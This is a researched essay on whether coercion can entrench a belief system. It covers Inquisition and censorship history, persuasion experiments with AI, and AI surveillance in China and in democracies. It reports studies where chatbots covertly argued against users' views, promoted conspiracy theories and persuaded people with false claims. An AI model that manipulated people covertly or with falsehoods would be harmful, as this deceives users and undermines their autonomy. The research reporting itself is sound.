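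The government mostly wanted obedience. When officials on the Amakusa islands discovered about 5,000 people with suspicious practices in 1805, they accepted promises to stop and punished hardly anyone. *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke’s Arguments for Toleration* points out that Locke assumed a religion in which salvation requires correct belief. A state that cares only about practice can get everything it wants by force.

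### Schools and generations

In all three countries, adults who had grown up in the old religion were the hardest to convert. The countries differed most in who taught the children. Morisco parents usually taught their own, in homes where the clergy had little influence. In Bohemia the Church controlled the schools and the pulpit, and the Protestant ministers had gone. Japan's temples registered families but did not replace what parents taught at home, so the faith survived where whole villages kept it secret.

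A government can therefore change a population's religion without changing many adults' minds, if it can stop parents from passing theirs on. Suppose non-Catholics fell from 90% of Bohemia's population to 2% over 160 years, or about six generations. If the rate was constant, a little over half of each generation's non-Catholics would have raised non-Catholic children, because 0.9 × 0.53^6 is about 0.02. The rate surely varied, and emigration accounted for part of the decline. But the calculation shows that a government can almost eliminate a religion this way even if half of the remaining families pass it on in each generation.

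Modern evidence also suggests that schools can change beliefs. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were markedly more antisemitic than other generations in surveys from 1996 and 2006. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a new Chinese politics textbook that provinces adopted in different years. Students who had used it trusted the government more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended, though some of their other views hardly changed. Both cases involved ordinary classrooms, where one teacher talks to dozens of children, whereas an AI tutor could teach each child individually.

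### What AI persuasion has achieved in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people in an online panel took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

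| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool later showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI was still more persuasive. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

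The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

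Conspiracy theories are a closer parallel to religious doctrine than policy proposals are, since believers often hold on to them against the evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could raise or lower their belief in it. A later correction reversed the increase, and instructing the AI to state only accurate facts made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A government with a monopoly on AI could leave out both the correction and the instruction.

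These experiments all gave the AI an attentive audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

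The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Part of the difference is probably due to the covert chatbot arguing only when users raised the subject, while the open one argued throughout. The study covered one policy, and the result might differ for a subject that people discuss more often.

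Concealment may also weaken the arguments themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of customers chose a promoted product when a shopping chatbot promoted it openly after a warning, compared with 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly reports that telling people an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory did not make the AI detectably less persuasive. Most of the persuasive effect came from facts and counterarguments, which an AI can present more fully when it isn't concealing its aim.

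Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the American midterm elections, in which one campaign that used AI to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

This is reassuring about democracies, but much less so about a government willing to use force. Proast's penalties were meant to make people listen, which these chatbots can't do on their own. But a state could require an hour with an official AI tutor at school, in prison or as a condition of employment. People with no choice may listen less openly than paid volunteers, or resent being made to listen, as Proast expected under harsh penalties. Nobody has measured how much of the 21 points would remain under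 compulsion.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study, found that 36 to 42% of the initial effect was left after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again surveyed 2,782 participants from their later study, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect among these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Among the people who had talked about charity, the conversations no longer had a detectable effect on a new donation.

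The two studies used different models and topics, but together they suggest that the fading slows. If an effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, only 1% would remain after five months, whereas about 15% remained in the later survey. Some people may change their minds for good while most drift back. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation reduced belief by about 20% on average, with no sign of fading after two months.

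A lasting shift of 2 points from a single 15-minute conversation is small, but an official tutor would hold many conversations. Repetition might add to the effect, merely stop it from fading, or start to bore people. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this open, and the eight-week trial doesn't settle it because its repeated arguments were covert.

All of these participants were also adults with opinions they had formed elsewhere, and they went back to friends, newspapers and search engines as soon as the conversation ended. The effects may have faded partly because of those other influences. If so, the experiments may understate what AI could do for a government trying to entrench a creed, which would try to remove those influences, as the Habsburgs did when they expelled ministers and burned books. The experiments could instead overstate AI's effect, because policy opinions are fairly easy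 to change, and a belief that holds together a person's family and community could be much harder to move.

### What would settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign children to be taught by an AI that promoted one creed, keep every rival source away from them for ten or fifteen years, and then give them free access to other views. Researchers would follow them into middle age to see whether they still held the creed when it put them at a disadvantage, and whether they taught it to their own children. A comparison group would need to be taught the same creed by humans in the same isolation, to separate the effect of AI from the effect of hearing only one creed.

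No ethics committee should approve this trial. The children couldn't consent, and their parents couldn't reasonably consent for them. Participants in research must be free to leave, but this trial would work only if they couldn't leave. If it succeeded, the harm might be permanent. Adults could volunteer for a milder version, but people who agree to hear only one side for a year are unlikely to be typical, and most of them would already have the beliefs they grew up with.

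Researchers could ethically run longer trials of open persuasion with adults, on subjects the adults care little about. These could at least show whether the effects of daily conversations accumulate. Researchers could also learn something about children by comparing strict religious communities that adopt AI tutors with similar ones that don't, although the communities that adopted them would probably differ in other ways. The best evidence may come from governments. If a state introduced a compulsory AI tutor one province at a time, as China did with its textbook, researchers could compare the pupils years later, provided the state let them ask and the pupils felt safe enough to answer honestly.

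## How established churches maintained orthodoxy

Established churches spent centuries making people behave like believers, whether or not force can produce belief. They did this mostly through administration. Almost everyone had a parish priest who knew whether they had taken communion at Easter, though few ever met an inquisitor.

### Keeping track of parishioners

In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a general council of the Latin church, ordered all Christians past early childhood to confess to their own priest at least once a year and to take communion at Easter. Anyone who failed to do so could not enter a church or have a Christian burial. This gave priests a simple annual check on conformity. Priests also learned a great deal from confession about what people thought and did, but the same decree forbade them to reveal it.

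In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every English parish to record its baptisms, marriages and burials. The Council of Trent required Catholic parishes to register baptisms and marriages in 1563. Registers had ordinary uses, such as proving someone's age, but they could also expose dissenters, because a couple whose children never appeared in the baptism book had probably taken them elsewhere.

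Bishops or their deputies checked on parishes through visitations, touring a diocese and questioning the clergy and lay officers. In England churchwardens did much of the reporting. They were local men who had to inform on their neighbours under oath. From 1559 anyone who missed church on a Sunday owed a fine of 12 pence, about a day and a half's pay for a labourer. In 1581 Parliament, worried about Catholics, added a penalty of £20, or roughly 600 days' pay, for each month of absence.

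### Denunciation, interrogation and penance

An inquisition was a church court that could investigate heresy without waiting for an accuser to bring a case. Popes began appointing inquisitors in the 1230s, and the Spanish monarchs obtained their own Inquisition in 1478, which lasted until 1834.

Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, describe how the Spanish Inquisition handled a case. It began with a secret denunciation, which a prosecutor and then the tribunal reviewed. If they thought the case strong enough, officers arrested the accused and held them in the Inquisition's jails, often for years. The main evidence was usually testimony from relatives and acquaintances. Inquisitors could use torture only in cases of major heresy, and in theory a confession made under torture counted only if the accused did not later withdraw it. Sentences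 ranged from a mild warning to burning, and the tribunals announced them at large public ceremonies. At the Inquisition's height in the mid-sixteenth century, more than a quarter of its trials concerned things people had said or written.

Carlo Ginzburg's *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976) describes the Inquisition's trials of Menocchio, a miller in north-east Italy. He thought the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms from milk, and that the angels had appeared in it like worms. Someone denounced him in 1583. The inquisitor questioned him repeatedly about where he had found these ideas and who shared them. Menocchio renounced his ideas, and the court sentenced him to life in prison and to wear a penitent's habit marked with a cross. It released him after about two years, on condition that he stayed in his village and kept wearing the habit. He kept talking about his ideas, and a second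 trial in 1599 ended in his execution.

Inquisitors imposed penance much more often than death, because they wanted heretics to return to the church and to name others. Penances such as wearing a cross on one's clothes also showed the whole village whom to watch.

### Handing the condemned to the state

Church law barred the clergy from shedding blood, so inquisitors could not execute anyone themselves. They handed stubborn or relapsed heretics to secular officers, usually with a formal plea for mercy that nobody expected the officers to grant. An officer who showed mercy risked excommunication as a protector of heretics.

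In 1401 an English church court found that a priest named William Sawtrey had returned to heresies he had renounced, including the belief that the bread of communion remains bread. The bishops stripped him of his priesthood and handed him over to royal officers, who burned him in London. In the same year Parliament ordered sheriffs and mayors to take the heretics whom bishops condemned and burn them in a high place where people could see.

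### Controlling books

Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* explains that censors could examine a book before it was printed or ban it afterwards. Spain adopted the first method in 1502, when its monarchs required a permit to print or import books and put bishops in charge of issuing them.

Systematic book bans began with a list that the University of Paris issued in 1544. Pope Paul IV published the first Roman list in 1559, and the Council of Trent's version, the Index of Forbidden Books, followed in 1564. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) describes the three parts of the Trent Index. One named heretics and banned everything they had written or ever would write. Another banned particular works by authors who were still in the church, and the third covered anonymous books. Anyone who kept or read a banned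 book risked excommunication and the loss of their property. The last edition of the Index came out in 1948.

The lists did reduce printing. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) compared authors on the 1544 Paris list with authors not on it. After the list appeared, the number of printed books by the banned authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to the others. A general slump in printing would have affected both groups, so this is good evidence that the ban affected printers. It is weaker evidence that the ban kept the books from readers, because presses in Geneva could still supply them. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano made a similar comparison for Venice, where printers had faced very little censorship until 1547, and also found that censorship affected publishing.

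### Tests for office and control of schools

A state could also keep dissenters out of influential positions. From 1581 Oxford made new students subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, and Parliament did not abolish most of the remaining university tests until 1871. The Test Act of 1673 required people in public office to take communion in the Church of England and to deny the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. The king's brother James resigned as head of the navy rather than comply, which confirmed rumours that he had become a Catholic. Tests like this took little effort to run, because the authorities only had to examine people who wanted a post. But they did not apply to the throne, and James became king in 1685.

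In 1662 Parliament also required every English schoolmaster and private tutor to obtain a bishop's licence and promise to conform to the church's liturgy. Sweden achieved more with fewer schools by having priests examine people on Luther's catechism, as its church law of 1686 required. Priests came to keep books that graded each member of a household on reading and understanding, and people who did not know the catechism could not take communion or marry. Most Swedes could read by about 1750, long before most villages had a school.

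This was one of the most thorough attempts anywhere to teach a whole population one creed. The church taught people to read so that they would share its beliefs, but some used the skill to develop their own. Groups of pious "readers" began meeting in homes to study religious books without a priest, although a law of 1726 forbade such meetings.

### The Cathars, from crusade to inquisition

The clearest medieval success was the suppression of the Cathars in Languedoc, now part of southern France. According to the churchmen who wrote about them, Cathars believed that an evil power had made the material world. They revered "good men" and "good women" who gave up sex, meat and property. Many local nobles protected them or left them alone. So when Pope Innocent III called a crusade in 1208, he wanted to replace these nobles as well as destroy the heretics, as Alvira Cabrer (2009) explains in *La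 Cruzada contra los Albigenses*.

An army of mainly northern French crusaders took Béziers in July 1209 and massacred its people. The local bishop had a list of about 220 suspected heretics, in a city of perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 people, so most of the dead were probably Catholics. A poet who supported the crusade wrote that its leaders had agreed to kill everyone in any town that refused to surrender, so that others would be too frightened to resist. Alvira Cabrer (2024), in *Violencias y «crímenes de guerra» durante la Cruzada Albigense*, also lists the largest early burnings: 140 people at Minerve in 1210, and 300 to 400 at Lavaur and 60 at Les Cassès in 1211.

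The crusade did not eliminate the Cathars. Crusaders earned their spiritual reward with 40 days' service and then went home, leaving their commander, Simon de Montfort, with a small force to hold a large and hostile territory. He died besieging Toulouse in 1218. The southern lords won back much of their land, and the Cathars began to practise openly again. The French king took over the war in 1226. Under the treaties that ended it in 1229, Count Raymond VII of Toulouse agreed to enforce the laws against heresy.

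Later that year a church council at Toulouse ordered every parish to appoint a priest and two or three laymen to search for heretics. Males from the age of 14 and females from 12 had to swear an oath against heresy every two years. Anyone who did not confess and take communion three times a year came under suspicion. Inquisitors arrived in the 1230s, and in 1245 and 1246 two of them questioned more than 5,000 people from the countryside near Toulouse. *Pinker tackles the Albigensian Crusade* (2011), a blog post that draws on specialist histories, reports that one of the two, Bernard of Caux, sentenced 207 people in about ten weeks. He sent 23 to prison, ordered the other 184 to wear crosses, and burned nobody.

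Each witness named other people, and inquisitors kept the statements so they could catch anyone who changed their story years later. The last known Cathar holy man in the region, Guillaume Bélibaste, died at the stake in 1321. An informer had befriended him in exile in Spain and persuaded him to return within reach of the authorities.

The whole campaign took 112 years. The war mattered mainly because it replaced uncooperative lords with cooperative ones, and the inquisitors then needed about another ninety years. The campaign succeeded only locally, since it did not prevent the Reformation two centuries later.

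### How many people died?

Popular accounts often say that the crusade killed 200,000 people or even a million. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) gives 200,000 in the text and cites the figure of a million in a footnote. *Pinker tackles the Albigensian Crusade* compares both tolls with the population of Languedoc, which it puts at about a million, a guess based on an estimate of 1.5 million for the following century. A million deaths would have left almost nobody alive, or killed two-thirds of the population if 1.5 million people lived there. The crusade historian Christopher Tyerman, however, writes that the region survived and became prosperous again. He also rejects the 20,000 deaths that the pope's representatives reported at Béziers, since he thinks only 8,000 or 9,000 people lived there.

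The blog post suggests that 100,000 might be closer to the truth, but says any total is speculation. Specialists are wary of such totals. Alvira Cabrer counts the victims of particular burnings and massacres but gives no overall total. *Death Estimates for the Crusades* (2019) reports similar scepticism among historians of the crusades to the east, for which published totals range from one to nine million.

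The chronicles are also partisan. Malcolm Barber notes in *The Albigensian Crusades* that one chronicler on the crusaders' side describes fifteen atrocities, not counting the executions of heretics, and blames the southerners for twelve. The war probably killed tens of thousands of people, many of whom were not Cathars, but the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

### Was there a Cathar church?

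Historians also disagree about what the inquisitors suppressed. In the traditional account, the Cathars had bishops, deacons and a shared doctrine with roots in the Balkans. Mark Pegg (2023) argues in *The Albigensian Crusade and the Early Inquisitions into Heretical Depravity, 1208–1246* that Catharism never existed as a medieval heresy and that nineteenth-century scholars invented it. In his view, villagers revered local holy people, and inquisitors' questions made their customs look like an organised religion. Defenders of the traditional account, such as Peter Biller, point to witnesses who mentioned heretical bishops and deacons, and to surviving books of doctrine and ritual.

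Alvira Cabrer takes a position between the two, arguing that churchmen imagined a united counter-church plotting to destroy Christendom, but most dissenters belonged to small, varied and scattered groups. This seems the most plausible reading. The surviving books make it hard to believe that scholars invented everything, but most of the evidence for a hierarchy comes from after the crusade began, when persecution may have pushed dissenters to organise. If the sceptics are right, the inquisitors defeated something much weaker than a rival church, and we can infer less from their success about how an orthodoxy would fare against organised opponents.

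### What the Spanish Inquisition left behind

Drelichman and colleagues tried to measure the long-term effects of persecution. They collected 67,521 records of Spanish trials and matched 57,924 of them to modern municipalities. For each place, they took the years with surviving records and calculated the share in which the Inquisition prosecuted at least one person there. They compared this share with present-day income, estimated from satellite images of lights at night, and with survey and census data on religion, education and trust. They allowed for differences in population, geography and social class.

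Places that had more persecution are now poorer, more religious, less educated and less trusting. The table converts the estimates into the difference between a place with a trial every year and a place with none. Few places came close to a trial every year, so most of the actual differences are much smaller. The last column covers only Castile and adjusts for how rich each place was in the early sixteenth century.

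| Outcome today | Main estimate | Allowing for early wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per person | 33% lower | 24% lower |
| Religious services attended per week | 0.45 more | 0.25 more |
| People with at least a secondary education | 5 percentage points fewer | 7 percentage points fewer |
| Trust in other people | 0.40 standard deviations lower | 0.47 standard deviations lower |

They estimate that annual output in Spain as a whole would be 4.1% higher if the Inquisition had never existed. Vidal-Robert's earlier paper, *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition* (2014), similarly associated every thousand additional trials with urbanisation rates 3 to 5% lower.

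These are correlations, and inquisitors may have chosen places that already differed from others. They lived on fines and confiscated property, so they had a reason to prefer rich towns. Persecution was about five times as intense in Castilian municipalities that had a hospital, which the study uses as a sign of early wealth, so it is unlikely that the Inquisition simply went to poor places. But many prosperous Castilian towns declined in the seventeenth century because of plague, heavy taxes and failing industries. Early wealth could therefore have attracted inquisitors and also given a town more to lose in that decline.

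Another problem is that just over half of the municipalities have no recorded trials, and the researchers often can't tell whether the Inquisition left a place alone or its records are missing. The income result also depends on the measure. When they used tax returns instead of night lights and included all their controls, the effect shrank by almost nine-tenths and was no longer statistically significant. The tax figures cover only 36% of municipalities and are distorted by tax evasion, so they may be the worse measure, but the difference is large enough to make the income result doubtful. Drelichman and colleagues say they can't strictly establish causation.

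The result for religion is the most directly relevant to whether enforcement can entrench a creed. If the relationship is causal, persecution was still raising church attendance more than 150 years after it ended. However, controlling for early wealth reduces the estimate by almost half and leaves it only weakly statistically significant.

### What censorship did to Italian scholarship

Blasutto and de la Croix studied 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities or academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. The median fell from 93 in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole hardly changed.

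Censorship fell mostly on the best-known scholars. Among those active in 1470–1539, the median censored scholar had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar overall. By 1680–1749 the ratio had fallen to about 6. Blasutto and de la Croix think talented people were moving to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a capable mathematician in Rome, gave up mathematics and became an authority on church law.

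To estimate how much of the decline censorship caused, they built a model in which each generation of authors learns from the previous generation's books. Each printer meets authors who could write either an orthodox or an unorthodox book, and specialises in whichever kind looks better. The kind with more books in circulation gives the next generation more to learn from, so an early lead tends to grow. In each generation, the ratio of unorthodox to orthodox printers is the square of the previous generation's ratio, multiplied by the share of unorthodox books that escape the censors.

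Without censorship, the tipping point is therefore 50%: unorthodox printing grows if it starts above that share and shrinks if it starts below. The model estimates that the censors removed 18% of unorthodox books, which raises the tipping point to about 55%. It also puts the unorthodox share before the Index at about 52%, between the two tipping points. Starting from 51.5%, the formula gives these shares:

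| Period | Without censorship | With 18% of unorthodox books removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1470–1539 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

This is worrying for anyone concerned about lock-in, because censors who missed more than four-fifths of their targets could still reverse the trend. But the result depends on Italy having been close to the tipping point. The unorthodox share would have shrunk without any censorship if it had started at 48%, and would have kept growing despite the Index if it had started at 56%.

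The main estimate is that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher by the last period, at 6.0 instead of 4.2. That means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. Other versions of the model put the increase in the logarithm between 27% and 59%. About half of the effect comes from the loss of banned books and half from the move to safer work. The fall in Italian incomes accounts for only 12%.

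The model leaves out other possible causes, such as changes in patronage or in where ambitious scholars chose to work, so it can't rule them out. Counts from modern catalogues also partly measure later fame, which a ban might increase. As a check, Blasutto and de la Croix ran the model for Great Britain without censorship, and its predictions came fairly close to actual British output. This gives the model some support, but Britain differed from Italy in many other ways. The finding that banned authors appeared in print less often is much more certain than any estimate of how much scholarship Italy lost.

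### Limits of information

Many dissenters still escaped these controls, often because the authorities didn't know who they were. Menocchio had been sharing his opinions with other villagers for years before anyone denounced him. People had good reasons to keep quiet, since they had to go on living beside the family of anyone they reported, and an inquisitor might ask why they hadn't come forward sooner. Those who did come forward sometimes had a grudge. The Spanish Inquisition let defendants list their enemies so that it could discount those people's testimony. This helped the innocent, but it also weakened true accusations made by enemies.

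Religious tests showed only what people did on one occasion. Many English Protestant dissenters took communion in the Church of England once to qualify for office, then went back to their own chapels. In 1697 the Lord Mayor of London, Humphrey Edwin, openly attended both Anglican and dissenting services. Official counts could also be wrong. In 1676 the bishops asked the clergy to count the Catholics in their parishes. The clergy reported fewer than 14,000 in England and Wales, which historians consider far too low.

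Books were even easier to hide than beliefs. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* notes that forbidden books circulated underground or came from presses the censors couldn't reach. In 1557 Julián Hernández smuggled Spanish New Testaments from Geneva into Seville, reportedly in barrels. The Inquisition arrested him after one of his books reached the wrong person. Galileo, under house arrest near Florence, had his last major book printed in the Dutch city of Leiden in 1638. But censors could make smuggling much harder. Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* describes two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well but couldn't get around the stricter controls of the late 1550s.

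### Limits of manpower

Even when the authorities knew about dissent, they often had too few people to deal with it. The Spanish Inquisition had sixteen tribunals in the territory of modern Spain, each with three inquisitors. The population was around 8 million in 1600, so there was one inquisitor for about 170,000 people. Unpaid local helpers, who joined mostly for the prestige, did much of the work. Drelichman and colleagues estimate that the Inquisition held about 136,000 trials in total, or 380 a year, which is roughly one for every 20,000 people. Because it could not watch everyone, it relied on frightening people with a few public examples.

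Teaching was harder to do with few people. Gerald Strauss, in *Luther's House of Learning* (1978), studied reports of parish inspections in Lutheran parts of Germany. Decades after the Reformation, inspectors were still complaining that villagers didn't know the Ten Commandments and that some pastors could barely teach them. Other historians reply that the inspectors went looking for faults and that towns did better than villages. Still, there were too few competent clergy, and a village whose pastor taught badly might have no other source of instruction.

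In Ireland, the Protestant government didn't have enough people to enforce the law. It banned Catholics from teaching in 1695, but when it asked local officials and clergy to report on Catholic activity in 1731, they counted about 550 illegal Catholic schools. The government knew roughly where the schools were but couldn't keep them closed.

### Limits of loyalty

A church with enough money could hire more informers and clergy, but it had to secure the loyalty of each one. In the early fourteenth century, inquisitors relied on Pierre Clergue, the priest of the Pyrenean village of Montaillou, for information about his parishioners. Clergue sympathised with the Cathars. According to Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's *Montaillou* (1975), he protected his friends and denounced his enemies, and the inquisitors did not arrest him until 1320.

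Magistrates could be equally unreliable. In the 1560s many town governments in the Netherlands avoided enforcing Philip II's heresy laws, partly because executions caused unrest and frightened foreign merchants. The English Parliament expected similar reluctance in 1670, when it passed a law against dissenters' religious meetings. The law gave informers a third of the fines they helped to collect and set a £100 fine for magistrates who refused to enforce it.

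The people at the top could also change the creed. In 1311–12 the Council of Vienne declared that anyone who insisted that usury, then meaning any interest on a loan, was not a sin should be punished as a heretic. In the 1830s officials in Rome told priests not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate, but the church never said that the council had been wrong. Pope Clement VII liked Copernicus's astronomy when he heard about it in 1533, but the church condemned it in 1616, then dropped Copernicus from its Index of Forbidden Books in the nineteenth century.

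The largest reversal concerned coercion. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the view that Catholicism no longer needed to be the state's only religion. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, while maintaining that this "leaves untouched" the traditional doctrine on society's duty to the true religion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose consulting stored copies of an institution's founders to prevent this kind of drift. The church had only its founders' writings, and the people who changed its teaching also had the authority to interpret those writings.

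## What AI surveillance and automated enforcement have done so far

Dissenters often escaped the established churches because the authorities lacked information, manpower or loyal subordinates. AI could reduce all three shortages. The evidence is best on information, because researchers have years of data from China, where police began buying facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s.

### Information: who is protesting

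*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, was the first systematic attempt to measure whether AI helps an autocratic government keep control. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats. They also searched almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial recognition by police and other security agencies. One such contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, specified a system covering at least 30 million people.

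Security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest, so the places with the most of it would also tend to have the most protests, and a simple comparison between places would be misleading. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects protests but is outside the control of both police and protesters. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in an area join in. The economists used 18 weather measures to predict when each area was likely to have unrest, then checked whether weather equally favourable to protest produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

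A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more, but cameras alone made no difference, presumably because nobody can watch all the footage. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that police AI was merely a sign of a richer or better-run area.

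The estimated cut of a quarter applies only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, not to all unrest. In average weather, having more police AI made almost no difference. The main estimate is also compatible with anything from practically no effect to a cut of about half. And although nobody controls the weather, the police chose where to buy AI. The economists allowed for differences in police hiring, but areas that bought more AI may also have recruited more informers or put more pressure on known activists.

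The study also can't show what people believed, since someone who stays at home because of the cameras may dislike the government as much as before. It provides little evidence about long-run stability, because its data end in 2020, two years before the protests against zero-covid. The economists themselves don't think China's political stability depends mainly on AI yet.

Newer research suggests that the effect on behaviour can fade. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two Chinese pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant, but the effect shrank over time, and reinforcing the surveillance did not sustain the effect. Chen and Zhan attribute this to people getting used to surveillance and reconsidering how risky it is to break the rules. However, they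 studied routine compliance, and people may be slower to relax about rules when breaking them means prison.

Protest in China has also continued. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 acts of dissent that year, 44% more than in 2024. Workers led more than half of those in the last quarter. As Carrozza and colleagues point out, surveillance makes organising riskier but doesn't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages or demolished homes. However, a strike over wages threatens an official ideology much less than an organised opposition does, and a government may tolerate it.

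The latest figures seem to show the opposite trend. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 acts of dissent between April and June, 45% fewer than a year earlier. But in February the government had ordered social media platforms to remove posts that incite "negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half, and thinks censorship probably explains much of the drop in its count. Censorship could distort any such count, including the rise in 2025. This is less of a concern for *AI-tocracy*, which found similar numbers when it checked its data against other sources, including Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.

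Better information also affects how a government treats everyone else. Xu (2020) found that as Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This fits Xu's theory that a government has to keep the whole population reasonably content when it can't identify its opponents, but can target them and spend less on everyone else once it knows who they are.

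Surveillance makes it harder to learn what people think because it gives them a reason to hide it. In an experiment in Kazakhstan, Karpa (2026) found that reminding people of possible surveillance increased self-censorship by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The increase was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 points among those who didn't. Trying to make people feel that their answers were more private had no detectable effect. The increases were small, but the people most affected were those best able to compare the official account with others, and a government would most want to know their real opinions.

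### Manpower: who watches the cameras

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could read. According to *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), after Edward Snowden exposed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of data, the only success the agency could show for billions of dollars in spending was catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that language models can now read the data that governments collect.

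Facial recognition already does something similar for cameras. Hong Kong's police announced in November 2026 that they would add it to the city's CCTV network, according to *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) from Crow's Nest, a daily digest of surveillance news. They aim to cover 60,000 cameras by 2028. Watching that many cameras around the clock, with one person per camera, would take 180,000 people working eight-hour shifts, several times the size of the city's police force.

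Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. But Xu found that digital surveillance increased local spending on public security. According to AsiaNews (2026), an official in Shaanxi province admitted that people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities are now outnumbered by those sent to monitor and block them. China's digital tools also depend on an older network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police.

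Democracies are using similar tools. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026) reports that in November 2026 London's police began a six-month trial that lets 100 officers photograph suspects without their consent and compare the photos with a million custody images. The force also planned to install permanent facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street in December. French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

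Facial recognition systems save officers the work of looking for faces, but officers still have to stop people, question them and make arrests. A facial recognition van in Southampton led to four arrests, according to Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) reports that cameras in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 passers-by without finding a match.

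### The same tools under different governments

*From Democracies to Autocracies* follows six AI systems from proposal to current use. They are police systems in the United States, Britain and China, a metro payment system in Russia, a welfare-fraud detector in the Netherlands and a military targeting system in Israel. The researchers found that the systems in democracies and autocracies shared many features that help authoritarian rule, such as police access to data collected for other purposes, gaps in the law, and human checks that do little in practice. They had expected these features to vary with the type of government.

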